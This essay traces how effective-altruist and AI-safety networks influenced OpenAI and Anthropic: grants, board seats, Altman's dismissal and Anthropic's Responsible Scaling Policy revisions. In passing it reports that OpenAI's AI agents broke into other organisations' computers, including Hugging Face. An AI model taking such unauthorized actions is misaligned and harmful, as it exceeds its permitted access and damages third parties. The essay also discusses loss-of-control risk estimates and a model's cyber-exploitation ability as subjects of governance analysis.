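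The next day Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for making AI available to everyone, and employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman supported both camps. OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter, and he told reporters that its researchers had also helped shape the employees' petition, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. In his August essay, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors.

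Each side accused the other of protecting its business. According to PPC Land (2026), critics said Anthropic wanted a ban to shut out competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replied that the signatories were pursuing their own interests. Companies profit when the products their customers need alongside their own become cheaper. Nvidia sells chips for running models and Microsoft rents out servers, so both benefit from free models. Mowshowitz also relayed jokes about looking forward to Microsoft publishing the code of Windows. He thought the signatures meant little because the letter did not oblige anyone to publish anything.

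Both accusations are plausible, but neither shows who was right about the danger. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that limiting access might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

### Whether Anthropic asks for more than its business needs

Amodei's three measures all suit Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and compulsory tests would be hardest on companies that publish weights. But he rejected a ban on Chinese open models, which would probably have helped Anthropic's sales most, because many American businesses would have lost their cheapest alternative to Claude. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, since terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

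Amodei's refusal to sign is better evidence, because OpenAI and Google had a similar interest in closed models and signed anyway. Signing would have done Anthropic no harm and spared it some hostility from customers, officials and its own investor. An executive who cared only about revenue would probably have signed and gone on lobbying in private. Commercial interest could also explain the refusal, since Anthropic depends more heavily than Google on selling access and has built its brand on caution. Axios suggests that the qualities that isolated the company also helped it take the lead. On balance, the refusal still suggests that Amodei meant what he said about the risks, but it does not show that he would publish Claude's weights if he thought them safe.

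Google and OpenAI publish open models, but Anthropic does not. If harmless open models are a public good, fear of misuse can't explain why Anthropic publishes none. It may have ordinary business reasons, such as preferring to spend its engineers' time on products or fearing that even a small model would reveal its methods.

A belief in catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily lead to closed weights either. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Opus 4 would help amateurs make biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a later post from the AI-safety community, estimates that open models with that ability would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It nevertheless advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases.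 Open weights let outside researchers study how models work and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The post argues that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths because they reduce the chance of a much larger disaster. The balance would change once models could speed up progress in AI research by about half. A company whose staff accepted this argument might have published a fairly dangerous model in 2025 and withheld a more capable one later.

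### Few cases, none of them independent

Eight companies are too few for statistics, and their decisions affected one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepSeek's success pushed Moonshot and OpenAI towards publishing, and Chinese competition later did the same to Meta. If the American companies' complaints about distillation are correct, some Chinese open models also got part of their ability from closed ones. Wang may have learned to worry about open weights and biology from the AI-safety community, so that community may have influenced even Meta.

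In July 2026 the open models closest to the frontier were Chinese, so it is hard to separate the effect of having no ties to the movement from the effects of Chinese policy and foreign customers' distrust.

The most useful case would be a company with strong ties to the movement, a mediocre model and few customers. Anthropic came closest in 2023, when it trailed OpenAI and earned little, and it kept Claude's weights private. Cohere and AI21 Labs, which had no such ties, also kept their main models closed until March 2024, when both published the weights of new models, Cohere's for non-commercial use only. Anthropic did not follow, but that month it released Claude 3, whose largest version rivalled GPT-4, so it never faced the same choice.

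## What shared staff, funders and board seats changed

Ties between effective altruism and AI companies, such as grants and board seats, are easy to document, but their effects are harder to establish. The best places to look for those effects are OpenAI, where the movement's largest funder gained a board seat in 2017, and Anthropic, which people from the movement helped to found, finance and oversee.

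### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. The priorities he would argue for were research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research, and they did not include release policy.

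OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as already sharing its values, so the grant was not meant to convert sceptics. It offered so much because it thought that, if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It accepted that the chance of a very large effect might be small.

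The grant's effect is harder to judge because Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. He had a personal reason to think well of OpenAI, and could discuss safety at home with two of its researchers whether or not he sat on its board.

Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had "resulted in concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". When someone asked much the same question on the movement's forum, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the grant, replied that he wasn't sure what he could share for legal reasons and that it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence". In general terms, he said, Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. An Open Philanthropy employee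 reportedly said that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

Moskovitz was more confident about the money. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", and the dates support him, since OpenAI was already 15 months old when the grant was made. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner and set up its profit-making arm before 2019, or its first donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI development and doubted that it had sped it up.

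A critic replied that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI would have existed anyway, because more money pays for more experiments and a single impressive result might persuade a company like Microsoft to invest. Moskovitz answered that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had announced. But most of that money never arrived. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore roughly a fifth of the total, enough that OpenAI would have noticed its loss.

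If Moskovitz has guessed correctly what OpenAI would have done without the grant, the grant kept it a pure non-profit for somewhat longer, which would be an effect in favour of caution. Some members of the AI-safety community think Open Philanthropy's endorsement helped OpenAI more than its money did, by attracting recruits and discouraging potential critics.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. Observers have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. If he did, the 2017 grant led indirectly to one of the votes that removed Sam Altman in 2023.

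### Anthropic's investors and trustees

Money from the movement probably mattered more at Anthropic, because it came before other investors were eager. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led the company's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with no known ties to the movement. Anthropic did not publish how much each man invested. In April 2022 it raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who championed effective altruism. His companies therefore supplied around 70% of the money in Anthropic's first two rounds.

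Seven months before ChatGPT, few investors would have paid so much for a stake in a laboratory without a product. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have trained smaller models that year or turned earlier to an investor with commercial demands. But it would not have waited long for money, since Google invested about $300 million within a year and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023. The movement's money may have brought Anthropic's growth forward by about a year, which supports the acceleration view at least as much as the influence view.

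Bankman-Fried's money did not give him control. Dario Amodei has said he saw warning signs, so he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

The trustees who elect directors have more formal power. When Anthropic presented its trust in September 2023, all five trustees had links to the movement or to the AI-safety community:

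- Zachary Robinson led the American arm of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later led the centre itself.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had long supported.
- Jason Matheny ran RAND, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and founded a non-profit for alignment research.

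The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and later a majority. In May 2024 it chose Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time. A year later the trustees chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Neither Kreps nor Hastings was known as an effective altruist.

Trustees with strong ties to the movement chose technology executives for their first two board appointments, which would be surprising if the trust were the movement's instrument. There is also no publicly known case of these trustees or their directors stopping Anthropic from releasing a model. They may have thought that experienced executives would best protect the company's mission. They may also have agreed with the founders so fully that they never needed to overrule them, in which case the trust's power would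 matter only after the founders changed their minds or left. Even then, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

### What a count of believers can show

Journalists have also tried to count the movement's supporters among Anthropic's staff. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell had publicly signed the pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. It thought dozens of their colleagues, and perhaps hundreds, had almost certainly signed too. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory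 combined.

Anthropic clearly has closer ties to the movement than its competitors do, but how much these ties affect its decisions is less clear. The company had more than 2,000 employees by then, so those who registered for the conference made up less than 1.5% of the staff. The figure for the pledge is an estimate, and the pledge concerns donations, so someone who signed it to pay for malaria nets may have no opinion about model weights. Three of the employees who registered for the conference were recruiters, which suggests one way selection works, since a company that recruits at such events will hire people who already agree with it.

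The counts would be more useful with dates. An employee who signed the pledge before joining Anthropic already held the belief, while one who signed later may have learned it from colleagues. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign, years before Anthropic existed, and he can't have chosen the company for its caution because he co-founded it. Self-selection is therefore a good reason to discount the ties of later employees but not those of the founders. Founders without such ties might also have kept their best models private.

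Individual hires with known tasks are better evidence of influence than total numbers of hires. Karnofsky, the most prominent person to move from the movement's largest funder to Anthropic, joined in January 2025 and led the revision of the company's safety policy that appeared in February 2026. The revision gave the company more freedom by dropping an earlier promise to hold back if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. An ordinary executive might have proposed the same change, but safety-minded colleagues would probably have trusted that executive less.

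Askell and Joe Carlsmith, another former Open Philanthropy employee, work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude. The company has also hired a researcher to study whether its models could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Few people outside the movement's circles took this subject seriously when the work began, and the research has no obvious customers. The movement's influence is easier to see here than in Anthropic's decision to sell access to Claude and keep its weights private, a decision almost any company in its position would have made.

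### The leaders' denials

Anthropic's leaders play down the connection. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the label, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was not a theme of the organisation.

Many members of the movement found this hard to accept. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and their wedding website in 2017 said that both were excited about effective altruism. Her critics thought she could have said, without adopting the label, that many people at Anthropic share the movement's principles. Some said her evasiveness made them less confident that the company would be honest when more was at stake. Others thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website. An Anthropic employee who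 identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotations gave a misleading picture, but had some sympathy for people whose words a journalist might take out of context. The employee thought Anthropic was much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than the movement's own organisations.

The denials are weak evidence about influence. After the collapse of FTX, Anthropic had a commercial reason to avoid the label, and people can drop a label while keeping the beliefs. But some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists, so its leaders may sincerely feel they don't belong to the movement.

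### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, in the most direct test so far of how much influence board seats give the movement. The non-profit's directors had full legal control of the company and no duty to maximise its profits, and two of the six had ties to the movement.

| Director | Position | Ties to the movement | Vote on Altman's removal |
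|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher at Georgetown University | Former Open Philanthropy analyst | For |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had served on the board of a charity that housed the movement's organisations | For |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None known, though he feared powerful AI | For; reversed within days |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | None known, though he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana | For |
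| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chair | None known | Took no part |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None known | Took no part |

The directors needed four of the board's six votes to remove Altman, and only Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo voted to do so. Toner's and McCauley's votes were therefore necessary but not enough on their own.

Sutskever started the process of removing Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever contacted her about his concerns. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Three directors had left in 2023 for various reasons, which created that majority.

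The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed her and did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

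OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would take over temporarily and that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. According to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, Toner said at the time that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Altman testified in 2026 that the board had given him little explanation beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, and called his removal an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026).

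### Why the board lost

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They could have followed Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had announced that it was hiring the two men to lead a new AI department. Besides their loyalty to Altman, the employees had a financial reason to want him back. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed.

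Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He soon signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

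During those five days, some directors did not put the survival of the business first. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. The talks ended almost immediately, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

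### Honesty or safety

Many people concluded that fear of AI had motivated the dismissal. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) mentions AI safety as the rationale people offered for it. At Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked him about a chain of connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, then to the founders of Anthropic. Toner had also published a paper that October which criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had recently supported removing her from the board, which makes it hard to see the two of them and the other two directors as a faction with a shared plan.

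The evidence that the directors acted because they distrusted Altman is stronger, and comes from people with different interests. Toner testified that no single cause explained the decision, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Murati, who had no known ties to the movement, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyer cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", DW reports. Altman told the court he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

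After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the finding about safety and published only a summary. But Emmett Shear, whom the old board had appointed interim chief executive, also said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

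The directors' silence also suggests that they did not believe Altman was about to release something dangerous. They badly needed a good explanation that weekend, and a non-profit whose purpose was to make AI safe could have defended a dismissal on safety grounds more easily than one based on a vague complaint about candour. Legal advice might explain why they said little at first, but Toner gave the same account under oath more than two years later.

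Still, some of Altman's alleged dishonesty concerned safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the company's internal safety board. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he knew of this only secondhand. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that its members had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. A director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has a stronger reason to object to being misled about safety than one who thinks mainly about revenue.

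In Toner's and McCauley's seats, two directors from ordinary business backgrounds would have heard the same complaints. They might well have ordered an investigation, found a successor and consulted Microsoft before acting. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Directors from business would probably not have dismissed Altman that November, although boards do sometimes remove successful executives for dishonesty. The movement's presence on the board therefore probably affected the outcome, though safety doctrine was not the main reason. Toner and McCauley took candour about a dangerous technology very seriously and were less afraid than most directors of damaging the business.

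The failed attempt to remove Altman reduced the influence of people like the directors behind it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which worked on the company's readiness for more advanced AI. OpenAI had begun to concentrate on products before Altman's dismissal, so the failed attempt cannot explain all of these changes. But it ended more than six years in which the movement's largest funder had either its own director or a former employee on the board. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they no longer believed a company's self-governance could reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

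### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano, one of the best-known members of the AI-safety community, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. In 2024 he left Anthropic's trust for a job at the US government's institute for testing advanced AI. He still advises the institute's successor, but will take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work that concerns OpenAI.

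In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these numbers were his own beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He thought developers should slow down when necessary. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the public should judge all AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

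OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want him. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that the company was under renewed scrutiny because its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A respected critic on the board could reassure regulators, customers and employees. But if OpenAI had wanted only reassurance, it could have found an expert less likely to say in public that the company was falling short.

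Christiano's power comes mostly from state officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, and the company made commitments about its governance before completing the change in October 2025. Open Philanthropy obtained a board seat through a grant in 2017, but the committee on which Christiano now sits has its authority because regulators bargained for it. His appointment alone is evidence that OpenAI wanted him there. His influence would become visible if the committee delayed a model that managers wanted to release and the other members would have approved.

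### The staff statement of July 2026

By then many people at AI companies were voicing fears like Christiano's. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in late July with the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" this automation. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, since a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. They were not calling for a pause, as Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

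Concern had spread beyond companies with strong ties to the movement. Eight of the first 20 signatories listed worked at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and four other founders. But four worked at Google and three at Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. This could mean that the movement's ideas had reached people with no connection to it. Researchers often change employers, and Zhao had come to Meta from OpenAI.

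Recent events are at least as good an explanation. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the statement came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. One signatory from Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI models can do. People who watch their own systems improve this quickly don't need a movement to alarm them, though the AI-safety community had given them a vocabulary for their fears and a list of remedies.

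Commercial incentives were not much of an obstacle to signing. Anthropic publicly welcomed the statement, and had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Altman did not sign, but said in a podcast released the same day that the leading laboratories might have to slow down voluntarily, according to Journal du Net's *IA : plus de 1 100 salariés d'Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta et Google* (2026). A slowdown that bound every company would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, and might even protect the leaders from competitors who were catching up. The signatories of 2026 therefore did not face the choice that OpenAI's employees faced in November 2023, when nearly all of those employees put their company's survival above the board's authority.

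## Decisions in which caution cost a company money

Keeping a best-selling model's weights private is profitable, so decisions that lose money are better evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Most of the documented examples come from Anthropic, which has several times given up sales or customers for what it described as safety or ethical reasons. At other times it has chosen the more profitable course.

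Four things matter in each case: how much managers could expect to lose, whether people in the movement had asked for the decision, whether reputation, recruitment or a shortage of computing power would explain it equally well, and how long the caution lasted. Anthropic's strategy makes the third harder to judge, because a loss from caution can be an investment in later sales. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money". By 2025 the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credited the company's focus on safety with winning over big businesses.

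### Claude before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot called Claude. Dario Amodei decided to continue testing it for safety rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2026 Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, according to NDTV. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Amodei could not have expected a loss of that size. Anthropic also had funding, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Investors with no interest in AI safety might have pressed the company to start selling its finished product. The movement's money may therefore have made the delay possible, whether or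 not its ideas contributed to the decision.

Amodei says he feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to make AI safe. People in the AI-safety community wanted companies to act on that fear. Anthropic first gave this reason publicly in March 2023, when it wrote that it had kept Claude for safety research and was releasing it now that public models had nearly caught up. By then ChatGPT was out, so safety was also a convenient excuse for being late. But the writer Gwern Branwen recalls a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, from which he understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research and let others release theirs first. If Branwen remembers correctly, Amodei already had this policy before ChatGPT's release made such an excuse useful.

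Reputation doesn't explain Anthropic's decision to delay Claude well, because few outsiders knew that Claude existed. Many people in the AI-safety community only later took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. A shortage of chips might have prevented a free service for millions of people, but not a small paid one. The best argument for a commercial explanation is that Google, which had weaker ties to the movement, was also keeping a chatbot from the public in 2022. But Google had a famous name and a search business to protect, and Anthropic had neither.

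Amodei thinks the world gained a few months. The gain could hardly have been more than three months, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after his decision. It may have been even smaller, because one member of the AI-safety community guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had heard how good Claude was.

### Disputed promises about the frontier

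Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, also came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier (the best abilities available in any model). Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with such a policy, since each was weaker than OpenAI's best model. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable model on the market.

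Some members of the AI-safety community accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Several employees replied that staff had described careful timing of releases as a general strategy, never as a commitment. No one has produced a written promise. Moskovitz and Branwen may have read more into Amodei's words than he intended, Amodei may have let two influential people believe something reassuring, or he may have changed his mind without announcing it. The first explanation is somewhat less likely because the two men formed similar impressions separately.

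Amodei has publicly defended competing at the frontier by arguing that a successful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures. The need for money is a simpler explanation. He told Perrigo in 2024 that leading models would cost about $1 billion to train that year, and the trend pointed to around $10 billion for the next generation. A company that always released the second-best model would have struggled to raise that much. Anthropic showed restraint while it had little to sell, and stopped when continuing would have threatened its funding.

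The AI-safety community disagreed about what a company worried about catastrophe should do, so the release of Claude 3 does not show that Amodei had stopped worrying. Some of the community's researchers think the world is better off because Anthropic advanced the frontier. One defender also pointed out that a model slightly better than GPT-4, released a year after it, could hardly have sped up the race much.

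### A policy with conditions for pausing

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before it trained or released more capable models. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

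The idea is unusually easy to trace to the AI-safety community. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They then pitched it to companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

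Based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the table lists the main changes that affect how much the policy could cost the company.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Sets the first conditions for pausing |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows up to six months between full tests, up from three; lets Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
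| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; adds public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
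| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the trust that elects most of the board a say over outside reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarifies when AI counts as having automated AI research; guarantees full risk reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with ordinary clearance |

Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused under this policy, so the promise to pause has not cost it any known sales. The safeguards did cost money. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, which includes filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says engineers had to build the filters into every product and keep them cheap to run, while other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to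 misuse without something like the policy. He was in charge of improving the policy, so he has a reason to favor it, but he also admits to doubting whether the result justified the effort. Few customers would pay extra for a filter against bioweapons, which makes this one of the clearer cases of an idea from the AI-safety community changing what a company built.

According to Anthropic (2026), the company also had minor compliance failures in its first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds, and it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

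#### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Amodei and the board unanimously approved the February 2026 rewrite, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which cites *Time*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told the magazine that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company could not use its own warnings to persuade governments. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest security standards without government help. The policy adds that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and those who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research.

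According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds that called for protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company as much in some other way. He thought this delay would be a mistake for Anthropic. He also thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgement of risk, because staff knew how much it would slow the company to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

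Anthropic therefore kept the promise while it cost little and dropped it when it looked likely to become very expensive. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and now expect Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. One reader of Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would stop the company from backing out later. Karnofsky answered that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, that his early proposals had included escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

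He is right about the proposals, but Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. Another of Karnofsky's readers raised the financial interest he has in the company through his wife, Daniela Amodei.

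Williams and Freund at first criticized the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to prefer it to the old one. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought an honest policy was better than one the company would not follow. They also noted that the change had not weakened any existing safeguard.

Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in two situations. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it must match them. If it has a clear lead, it must wait until it either can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic could lose its lead by keeping this promise, but the promise does not require it to fall behind.

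### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only selected organisations could use the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

Some people suspected that Anthropic's caution was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not test the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It accepted that the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt". Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours was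 undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, even though 80,000 Hours had published a video expressing alarm about the model within days of the announcement.

Outside tests support part of Anthropic's claim. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models equal because they used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

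The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Epoch AI notes that spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype and general access would probably have forced everyone to fix software much faster.

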